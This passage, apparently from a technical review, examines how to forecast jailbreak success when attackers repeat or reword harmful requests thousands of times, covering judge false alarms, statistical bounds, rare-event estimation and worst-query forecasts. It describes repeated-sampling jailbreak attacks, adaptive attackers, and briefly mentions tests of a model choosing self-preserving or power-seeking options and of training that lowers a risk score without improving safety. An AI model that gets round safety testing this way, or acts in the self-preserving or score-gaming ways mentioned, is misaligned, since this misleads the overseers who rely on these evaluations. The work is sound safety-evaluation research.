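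*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger human check, of 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged. The answers came from four open models and several attack methods. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, even though partial compliance counted as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) In one comparison of attacks, repeated sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after multiplication by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that people upheld.

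That correction assumes each success is based on a single flag, but a prompt may have many. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, at least one of ten would be right 91% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first. This helps much less with prompts whose failure probability is near zero. If only 2% of flags were right, as Biroli found on the hardest prompts, ten flags would include a truly harmful answer only about 19% of the time.

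*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false alarms often inflate success rates less with repeated sampling than with one answer per prompt. Most successful runs had several harmful answers, so one false alarm rarely decided the result. The researchers had people check the cases where it could, those in which the judge had flagged only one of a prompt's answers, and then corrected the success rates. The rates dropped substantially in some settings, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than a single attempt.

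The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different parts of the distribution. A prompt with p = 0.1 produces about ten harmful answers in 100 attempts, and one false alarm does not change its status. On a prompt with p = 0.00001, a judge with a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for every real failure. An overall success rate can therefore be nearly right even when almost all the failures recorded in the lower tail are judge errors.

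### What would separate the explanations

Testers can separate the explanations by adding prompts and by checking the flagged answers on the last prompts to fail.

| Cause of the exponential part | When testers add similar prompts | When people check the flags on the last prompts to fail |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum failure probability | Break settles near 1 divided by the minimum | Many flagged answers are harmful |
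| Too few prompts | Break keeps moving to larger N | Many flagged answers are harmful |
| Constant false-alarm rate | Break settles near 1/ε | Nearly all flagged answers are safe |

The new prompts have to resemble the old ones, since a different kind of request could have a different lower tail. There also have to be enough of them. If a thin-tailed distribution has a true minimum of 0.1%, a few hundred prompts may not include any close to it, and the break will keep moving as though there were no minimum. In the log-normal example, going from 159 to 15,900 prompts moves the point where the exponential takes over only from about 240 attempts to 970. Halder and colleagues' curves would be stronger evidence for a true minimum if the break stayed in place on a much larger set of prompts.

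Checking only flagged answers takes far less work than labelling every answer. With 20 prompts that never truly fail, 10,000 attempts on each and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, people would read about 200 of the 200,000 answers. If they reject a flag, testing on that prompt should continue. Otherwise the prompt would count as unbroken after fewer attempts than the rest, as happened in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*.

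Judging the same answers again takes even less work, but it removes only errors that vary from one judgement to the next. A second judge may make the same mistakes as the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, one judge was right only 17% of the time.

Requiring two judges to agree also increases the number of missed failures. In Biroli's audit, people upheld 88% of the flags on which Granite and HarmBench agreed, but the two judges agreed on only about 15% of the harmful answers that at least one of them had flagged. If the missed answers were spread evenly over the prompts, this rule would require six to seven times as many attempts to reach the same point on the curve.

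People also need to read some of the answers that the judges passed, because missed failures could hide a true minimum failure rate. Biroli's audit drew answers from the whole set, so its 3% rate gives little information about the hardest prompts. If that rate held on every prompt, even the hardest would almost certainly fail within a few hundred attempts. Finding no harmful answers among 300 passed answers from the hardest prompts would put the missed rate there below 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a hidden minimum of 0.1% would take about 3,000 passed answers, again with none harmful.

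## Prompts that have never failed in testing

Forecasts at large budgets depend mostly on prompts that have never failed in testing. Zero observed failures rule out a high failure probability, but they don't show whether a prompt fails with probability 0.001 or never fails.

### The rule of three

A prompt with failure probability p gets through n attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when

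p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is a 95% upper bound on the failure probability, because any larger p would give zero failures in n trials less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives −log(1 − p) = 2.996/n. The left side is close to p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts without a failure (n) | Exact 95% bound on p | 3/n |
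|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 150 | 1.98% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Among prompts with no failures, the share with p above the 95% bound depends on the distribution of p and need not be 5%. After 100 attempts per prompt, that share would be less than 1% if p followed the Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15, and about 7% if p followed the log-normal with the same mean and second moment.

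A bound that holds for all 159 prompts in a set at once has to be looser than a bound for one prompt. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/159 raises the bound from 3/n to about 8/n. If none of the 159 prompts fails in 100 attempts, testers can also pool all 15,900 attempts and conclude that the average p is below about 0.02%. But a single prompt could still have a p of 3% if p were zero for all the others.

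The rule gives only a weak limit on the chance of failure in future attempts. At its upper bound on p, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts, (1 − p)^n, is 5%, so a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts could still have a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 100. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt has at most a 10% chance of failing in N attempts, testers need about 28.4 × N attempts without a failure. For N = 10,000, that is about 284,000 attempts on one prompt.

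### From a zero count to a forecast

Forecasters fill this gap with an assumed distribution of p. A share S(n) of prompts survives n attempts, and a share S(n + N) survives another N as well. For a prompt with no failures in n attempts, the chance of at least one in the next N is therefore

1 − S(n + N)/S(n).

The next table shows this formula's results for a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts, under each of the four distributions with a mean of 0.1 and a second moment of 0.03.

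| Distribution of p | Prompts with no failures, of 159 | Their average p | Chance of a failure in the next 100 | In the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 45 | 0.34% | 21% | 56% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 1.4% | 68% | 99.4% |
| p = 0.01 or 0.32 | 41 | 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| p = 0 or 0.3 | 106 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

The prompt's own record is the same in every row, so the differences come from the assumed distribution. The other prompts provide some evidence about which row is right. The Beta distribution and the mixture of 0.01 and 0.32 predict similar numbers of prompts with no failures, but the Beta distribution predicts about 16 prompts with exactly one failure, while the mixture predicts about 42.

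Such evidence only narrows the forecast to a range. Suppose testers knew the exact expected counts from 100 attempts per prompt, and these matched the Beta distribution. The limits on S(10,000) in the earlier table, 2.9% to 8.1%, would imply that between 72% and 90% of the prompts with no failures would fail at least once in the next 9,900 attempts.

### Safety tests that repeat each prompt

Many safety benchmarks run each prompt one to three times. A prompt with failure probability p = 0.01 has a 97% chance of passing three attempts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, proposes running each prompt many more times, at several temperatures. The prompts come from AIR-Bench, a benchmark organised by the risk categories in regulations and company policies.

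The conference version, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), sets out a schedule of 100 attempts per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In a calibration run on Gemma 3n E4B, the share of answers that failed rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.

Broadwater makes fewer attempts at higher temperatures because intermittent failures should appear sooner there. In the calibration run, however, the failure rate rose only 1.4-fold, while the schedule cuts the attempts fivefold. For a prompt with no failures, the upper bound on its failure probability p is about 3% after the 100 attempts at temperature 0 but about 14% after the 20 attempts at 0.8.

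Broadwater also warns that repeated answers may be correlated, for instance because they share server conditions, which would make uncertainty estimates too optimistic. If 100 answers carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the bound would again be 14%. Spreading the attempts over different times and server loads would make correlation less likely.

### Hidden failures among 5,694 prompts

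In a larger study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how many prompts that never failed in a short test failed in a longer one. They ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts through Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B at temperature 0.2, with five attempts per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

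| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 attempts | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 attempts | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 attempts | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 attempts | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 attempts | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The share of unsafe answers barely changed between the two runs because it estimates the average per-prompt failure probability p, but ASR@N for Qwen doubled from 13.5% to 27.3%. A developer who looked only at the share of unsafe answers would miss that increase.

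Even 150 attempts without a failure did not show that a prompt was safe. Seven prompts for Qwen and eight for Gemma failed in the five-attempt run but not in the 150-attempt run.

The published totals also allow a rough test of the Beta model over a thirtyfold extrapolation. For Qwen, the Beta distribution that matches the five-attempt results (7.50% unsafe answers and 771 prompts with a failure) has α ≈ 0.04 and β ≈ 0.55. It predicts that 14.0% of the prompts with no failures in the short run would fail in the long one, but 16.0% did. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts about 2.3%, well below the measured 3.8%. Both forecasts underestimated the risk, as most of the SABER forecasts did.

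### Ranking prompts by their content

A Beta forecast gives every prompt with no failures in five attempts the same chance of failing later. Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether using the text of a prompt could improve on this forecast. They trained a model made of many small decision trees (XGBoost) to predict failures in the five-attempt run. Its inputs were a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning and 35 simple features of the text, such as its length and readability. The training data used to score each prompt excluded the results of all prompts with the same intent and all results from the longer run.

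The prompts with no failures in five attempts were then ranked. In the top tenth for Qwen, 201 of 493 prompts (40.8%) failed in the longer run, 2.54 times the rate expected from a random selection. In the top tenth for Gemma, 40 of 561 prompts (7.1%) failed, a rate 1.87 times that expected from a random selection.

Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. Sorting prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed gave 2.40 times the random rate for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. Prompt length was an unreliable guide, since starting with the longest prompts gave 0.82 times the random rate for Qwen but 1.64 times for Gemma.

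The ranking makes follow-up testing more efficient, but it can't establish that the remaining prompts are safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth. The prompts that failed in the longer run came mostly from the upper part of the lower tail, since a prompt with p = 0.0001 has only a 1.5% chance of failing at least once in 150 attempts. No one has tested whether content also predicts which prompts fail once in 10,000 attempts.

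A smaller test used the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark and increased the number of attempts per request from five to 25. There were between 2 and 21 hidden failures, depending on the instructions to the model and the definition of a failure. The top tenth again contained more of them than chance would predict, but with so few failures this is weak evidence.

To check the judge, one of the two researchers scored 200 answers without seeing its labels. The researcher's labels matched the judge's on 80.0% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.598 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researcher agreed with 81.1% of the judge's flags, but counted 19 of the 100 answers that the judge had labelled safe and coherent as failures. If that rate held for all such answers, the judge would have missed far more failures than it flagged. However, the 200 answers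 were not a random sample of the run, since the judge had flagged about 90 of them.

The false alarms probably cluster on certain prompts. If 19% of the flags were wrong for each model, about 1.4% of Qwen's answers would be false alarms. If they were spread evenly, 88% of prompts would have had at least one within 150 attempts, but only 27% had any flag. Some of the hidden failures could still be judge errors, because one flag in 150 attempts was enough to count.

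### Sampling the prompts with the fewest failures

Testers can also use the results so far to choose which prompt to try next. Kazdan and colleagues always choose the prompt with the fewest failures, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Until every prompt has failed at least once, this amounts to setting each prompt aside after its first failure and continuing with those that haven't failed.

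In the Beta example with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15, an average of 100 attempts per prompt would then allow about 370 attempts on each surviving prompt. The 95% bound on p for a prompt with no failures would fall from 3% to 0.8% without increasing the total number of attempts.

This suits forecasts at large N because prompts that fail often contribute almost nothing to S(N), so more precise estimates of their p hardly matter. Kazdan and colleagues support the idea with a calculation based on the naive estimate, which uses each prompt's observed failure rate. With b attempts on a prompt, the variance of its estimated survival probability is approximately

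N²·p·(1 − p)^(2N−1)/b.

For a fixed total number of attempts, the variance of the average is smallest when each prompt's share is proportional to the square root of p·(1 − p)^(2N−1), which peaks at p = 1/(2N). For N = 1,000, a prompt with p = 0.0005 should receive about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.01.

The ideal share falls again for even smaller p, and a prompt that can never fail should receive no attempts. The actual rule has no way to identify such prompts, so it keeps allocating attempts to them. The calculation assumes that testers know every p, and Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that its result also applies to the Beta-binomial fit.

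They showed the gain only on simulated data, because they could not easily isolate it in their real data. When half the problems had a success probability of 0.3 and the other half could never be solved, uniform sampling made the forecasts of pass@1000 too high, because the fit could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. Adaptive sampling corrected this with far fewer attempts.

In the simulation with 64 problems, adaptive sampling reduced the typical error of the Beta-binomial forecast from 0.41 to 0.24 percentage points. The error of the binned fit fell from 17 to 5 points. The largest gains came when most problems were easy and a few were very hard.

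When most problems were hard, there was little or no gain, because few were solved early enough to free attempts for the others.

Setting aside prompts that have already failed brings little gain in safety tests of well-defended models. For Gemma, only 84 of the 5,694 prompts failed within five attempts, so setting them aside would free less than 2% of the budget. Ranking prompts by content could help more, because it distinguishes between prompts that have never failed.

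### Measuring very small probabilities directly

If testers could measure p for each prompt that has never failed, they could average (1 − p)^N over the test set without assuming a distribution. The measurements would need to be accurate mainly for p near 1/N. At N = 10,000, mistaking p = 0.0001 for 0.0002 lowers a prompt's estimated chance of never failing from 37% to 14%, while the same relative error at p = 0.000001 lowers it by only one percentage point.

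One approach is importance sampling, which draws samples from a different distribution, where failures are common, and then corrects for the difference. For a single prompt, testers can sample answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time. About 100 of 500 answers from the altered model would be harmful. If the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. Together they count as 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives the correct p of 0.0001. Sampling the original model directly would take 10,000 answers to produce one failure on average.

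In practice, the ratios vary between answers. If the altered model rarely writes the harmful answers that the original would give, most samples miss them and the estimate is usually too low. It is correct on average only because a few samples contain answers with very large ratios.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

In an early application to language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a model produces a particular next token on randomly drawn inputs. They used temperature 0, so each input either produced the token or did not. The probability they studied is therefore an average over inputs and does not describe how p varies between prompts.

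"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran three small models, with one to four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources to measure how often they output each token. It then tested its estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), allowing only 65,536 model calls per estimate. The measured probabilities are themselves uncertain at the low end, because a token with probability 10^(−9) would be expected to appear only about four times.

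Importance sampling searched for inputs that made the token more likely. Activation extrapolation instead fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extended it into the tail. Both beat direct sampling with the same number of model calls, and importance sampling did best.

That ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Because their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which testers would not have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the unadjusted estimates. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, while the main activation method tended to overestimate.

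Parulekar and Liu added a splitting method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. An event with a probability of 10^(−9), for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Their method moves gradually towards internal activations that would produce the token. It was less biased than the older activation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate.

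### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt, which is the probability used in attack success forecasts. They sampled from an altered model, made by adjusting the original's internal activations, and kept it close to the original so that the probability ratios between the two models would not vary too much.

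They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests at temperature 1, without any attack. The next table compares these with a single answer at temperature 0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

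Some of these failures could be false alarms. But Olmo answered each request 10,000 times, and for 82% of the requests the judge flagged none of the answers. If the judge's false-alarm rate is the same for every request, it can be at most about two in 100,000.

Importance sampling generally matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a p of about 0.0001 from 500 samples. But when Angell and colleagues compared the two methods, they left out the requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how accurate importance sampling is when p is well below 0.0001. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^(−12), which is far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

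A low p also applies only to the exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack the model being tested. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated p rose from about 10^(−7) for the original wording to 0.28 for the most harmful rewording. A prompt with no failures in 10,000 attempts can have a close paraphrase that fails within a few attempts.

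*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics that does not require altering the model. The method starts with one answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring answers with more extreme scores. Repeating this many times produces a chain of increasingly unusual answers. Dorman and colleagues ran chains with different strengths of this preference and combined the results to recover the original probabilities.

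One test of the method used a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. It measured how often continuations of one fixed opening were very hard to read, and how often the model itself gave them a very high or very low probability. The comparison was with about 4.2 million directly sampled continuations. For a similar number of generated tokens, the chains reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could.

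Dorman and colleagues discarded chains that had not settled and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole chains. When they compared the results with those from chains half as long, some estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly 100%, so they consider those estimates reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

| Study | Probability measured | Range checked by direct sampling | Main requirement |
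|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A given token after a random input | 10^(−9) to 10^(−5) | Known input distribution |
| Parulekar and Liu | Same | Same | Access to internal activations |
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to one prompt | About 10^(−4) and above | Access to the model's weights |
| Dorman and colleagues | An extreme score for one prompt | Down to about 10^(−6) | A score that changes gradually |

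The method needs a gradual score, which is an obstacle in safety testing. Readability changes a little with each edit, but a yes-or-no judge gives the chain no direction until the first harmful answer appears. Dorman and colleagues suggest a smoother score that rises as an answer gets closer to the behaviour of interest. The basic form of the method needs only the model's answers, not its weights, which is an advantage for outside testers.

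## Which risks depend on the lower tail and which do not

Small failure probabilities matter a great deal when an attacker repeats one request thousands of times. They matter much less when thousands of users each send a different prompt once, because a few prompts with high failure probabilities then cause most of the failures. A forecaster must therefore decide which risk to forecast before choosing a method.

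### Four forecasts from one population

The table compares four forecasts that are easy to confuse. In it, m₁ is still the average failure probability, M is the number of fresh prompts drawn at random, and F(t) is the share of prompts with p at or below t.

| Forecast | Formula | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that fail at least once in N attempts each | 1 − average of (1 − p)^N | Lower tail, when N is large |
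| Expected number of failures among M fresh prompts, tried once each | M·m₁ | Average p |
| Chance of at least one failure among them | 1 − (1 − m₁)^M | Average p |
| Largest p among them | At most t with probability F(t)^M | Upper tail |

A prompt keeps the same p on every attempt, so ASR@N raises 1 − p to the power N before averaging over prompts. With fresh prompts, each attempt has a new p and avoids failure with probability 1 − m₁, so the averaging comes before the power. By Jensen's inequality, N fresh prompts are at least as likely to produce a failure as N attempts on one random prompt. For the Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15, the probability of at least one failure is 65% with ten fresh prompts and 41% with ten attempts on one prompt.

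Feng and colleagues draw this distinction for online traffic in which only a share h of prompts is harmful. If the harmful prompts all repeat one request, N prompts count as about hN attempts in the power law. If each harmful prompt is new, the average p over all traffic is h·m₁.

Repeated attempts produce fewer first failures because their results are correlated across the population, even though they are independent for a fixed p. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the correlation between two attempts on the same random prompt as 1/(α + β + 1) for a Beta distribution, or 0.22 in this example. The correlation depends only on the first two moments of p, so it is also 0.22 for the log-normal and the two discrete mixtures matched to this Beta earlier. Their ASR@1000 values range from 33% to almost 100%, so the correlation provides little information about the lower tail.

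A small population shows how much the four forecasts can differ. Of every 1,000 prompts, one has p = 0.5, 199 have p = 0.001 and 800 have p = 0.000001. Each of the last two columns changes one group and keeps the others the same.

| Forecast | Original | p = 0.5 lowered to 0.001 | p = 0.000001 raised to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@10,000 | 20.8% | 20.8% | 70.6% |
| Expected failures, 1,000 fresh prompts | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
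| Chance of at least one failure among them | 50% | 18% | 54% |
| Chance that the largest p among them is 0.5 | 63% | 0% | 63% |

Fixing the worst kind of prompt removes 71% of the expected failures but leaves ASR@10,000 unchanged. If the 800 safest prompts become a hundred times more likely to fail, ASR@10,000 more than triples, but expected failures rise by only 0.08. Qwen 2.5 7B fits this pattern on AIR-Bench, where its rate of unsafe answers stayed stable at 7.5% while the number of failing prompts doubled.

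The average is the easiest of these quantities to estimate, since one attempt on each of many random prompts is enough. But when failures are rare, it depends mostly on a few prompts that the test may not include. A random set of 1,000 prompts from this population has a 37% chance of containing none with p = 0.5. In that case, even if testers measured every p in the set perfectly, they would expect about 200 failures among a million new prompts, when the true figure is 700.

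### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues address this problem by extrapolating the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities, p, of queries in an evaluation set. They estimate the value of p that only one query in M exceeds and use it as their forecast of the largest p among M queries in deployment.

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. The maximum of many random values tends towards one of three types of distribution, and they assume the Gumbel type. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. If this assumption holds, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is nearly linear in that score when scores are high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores by least squares and extend it.

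On this line, −log p for the one-in-M query falls as a power of M. Suppose that one query in 100 has p above 10^(−8) and one in 1,000 has p above 10^(−4). The exponent halves when M grows tenfold, and it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2) for one query in 10,000 and 0.1 for one in 100,000, even though the test may not have produced a single harmful answer.

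Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three risks. The worst-query risk is the largest p. The behavior frequency is the share of queries with p above a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. None of the three depends on how many queries have p close to zero.

The main tests used four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models) and 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a particular sentence or keyword instead of sampling answers. Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

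| Forecast | Evaluation queries | Deployment queries | Gumbel-tail error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 100 to 1,000 | none (a share of queries) | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were below 0.02 because nearly all the probabilities were tiny.

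Larger evaluation sets helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's worst-query error by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the baseline. For behavior frequency, the baseline's error grew with more data. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, and adding more of those does not correct the fit in the tail.

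The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so both are biased, but the baseline's bias is more dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is.

The baseline that Jones and colleagues call log-normal assumes that log(−log p) is normally distributed, whereas the log-normal distribution in the earlier sections assumes that log p is. The baseline's poor results also concern the upper tail, so they are not evidence against log-normal forecasts of ASR@N.

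A smaller experiment came closer to measuring harmful answers. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in each answer. Their worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, while using the largest p in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of a factor of three. When the largest p was below 0.5 in evaluation but above it in deployment, their forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

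They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, depending on its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). For single questions, their forecasts were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. For scores that combined ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

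Jones and colleagues state several limitations. The line is fitted to ten values, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and the set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their evaluation sets. They assume that both sets come from the same distribution, although attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. They also give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts.

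Angell and colleagues object to using one fixed sentence, since a model can give the same harmful information in many other words. They use importance sampling to estimate p for harmful answers in general, then use the observed distribution F to calculate 1 − F(t)^M, the chance that the highest p among M queries exceeds t. Their forecasts matched the deployment results well when they randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. That split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets, which makes the task easier than forecasting for new requests.

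### Kinds of prompt that the test never sampled

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Gumbel-tail method on real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They forecast the largest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

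They trace the error to three sources. The first is random noise in the highest scores. With ten points and the usual way of placing them on the plot, this noise pushes the forecast upwards on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is curvature in the tail, which can push the forecast either way. The third is the absence of a rare kind of prompt from the evaluation set, which always makes the forecast too low.

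If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. A curve fitted to ordinary prompts cannot reveal these rare ones if the two kinds have little in common. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance in the same way, so their query sets probably contained fewer of these unusual prompts than real traffic does.

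Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to a straight line, rather than changing the forecasting method. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that alters the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so testers should also check the model with measurements not used in training.

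### Attackers who learn from refusals

A forecast of ASR@N assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. If an attacker learns from refusals, the chance of at least one failure on a prompt becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N),

where p_j is the chance of a failure on attempt j when all earlier attempts have produced none. If p starts at 0.001 and every refusal helps the attacker raise it by 5%, the chance of a failure within 100 attempts is 93% instead of 9.5%. Testing the same prompt with independent attempts would place it in the lower tail and greatly underestimate this attacker.

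Learning from earlier attempts does not always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports early experiments in which ten adaptive turns did no better than ten independent repeats of the first turn. Dependence between attempts can also slow an attack, because near-identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less than a fresh one would.

The overall curve does not show which of these is happening. If each prompt's p is fixed, the average p of the unbroken prompts falls as N grows, whereas learning by the attacker raises it. A local exponent that climbs with N could therefore come from a thin lower tail or from an improving attacker. To distinguish them, testers can look at the order of results on prompts that failed several times. If attempts are independent and p is fixed, failures are as likely early in the run as late.

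Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that revises its prompts over several rounds with one that does not. On the model Vicuna-7B, the revising attack was 32 percentage points ahead when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and the other only one, but 50 points behind when both could generate up to five. The change also cut the number of separate searches from five to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of answers alone.

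### Rewording the prompt or resampling the answer

Even without learning, "100 attempts" can mean 100 wordings of a request with one answer each, or one wording with 100 answers. *Escaping Alignment* treats these as separate budgets. With N variations of a prompt and K answers to each, the chance that the prompt produces no failure is

[average of (1 − q)^K over variations]^N,

where q is the failure probability of a single variation. The prompt's p is the average of q.

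Suppose half the variations of a prompt have q = 0.2 and half never fail, so p = 0.1. Each of the three tests below consists of 100 attempts.

| Variations (N) | Answers to each (K) | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |

The two budgets are interchangeable only while Kq is well below 1 for nearly all variations. Then (1 − q)^K is close to 1 − Kq, and only the total NK matters. In Biroli's fits, this holds for K well below about six on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and well below about eight on the 7B version. Beyond that, further answers to the same variation add less and less.

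The budgets also have different exponents. In the barrier model, the failure probabilities of one prompt's variations follow a power law near zero, even though p is approximately log-normal across prompts. The fitted exponent for a typical prompt at temperature 1 is 0.41 on the 3B model and 0.12 on the 7B model. When K, the number of answers per variation, is already large, multiplying it by ten would reduce the share of unbroken variations by about 60% on the 3B model and 25% on the 7B model.

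A curve measured by resampling fixed texts therefore does not forecast an attack that rewords them.

### Whether α carries over

Feng and colleagues write that their fitted parameters describe one set of prompts under one combination of attack, model and judge, and are "not universal constants". In their SABER fits, α was 0.16, 0.37 or 0.99 depending on the attack, even though the 159 prompts, the model (GPT-4.1-mini) and the judge were the same. If 20% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts, the predicted share still unbroken after 10,000 is 9.6% with an α of 0.16 and 0.2% with an α of 0.99.

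Changing the prompts can alter α as well. In principle, the group with the heaviest lower tail determines the exponent at very large N, so changing only the groups' proportions leaves it the same. But at the number of attempts testers can realistically run, the proportions do affect the exponent. In the earlier example of two groups with exponents of 0.8 and 0.1, raising the second group's share from 0.5% to 5% lowered the local exponent at 100 attempts from 0.72 to 0.40. A test set with a different mix of requests from real traffic can therefore give the wrong α even if it covers every kind of request.

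Forecasts for held-out halves of one benchmark, such as those in *Escaping Alignment*, test whether a fit carries over to similar prompts. They provide little evidence about a different benchmark, and none about an attack method invented after the fit.

### What a safety claim should state

Anyone making a claim about repeated attempts should first specify which quantity they mean. "The model fails 0.07% of the time" describes the average p. The small population above has that average, but a fifth of its prompts fail within 10,000 attempts.

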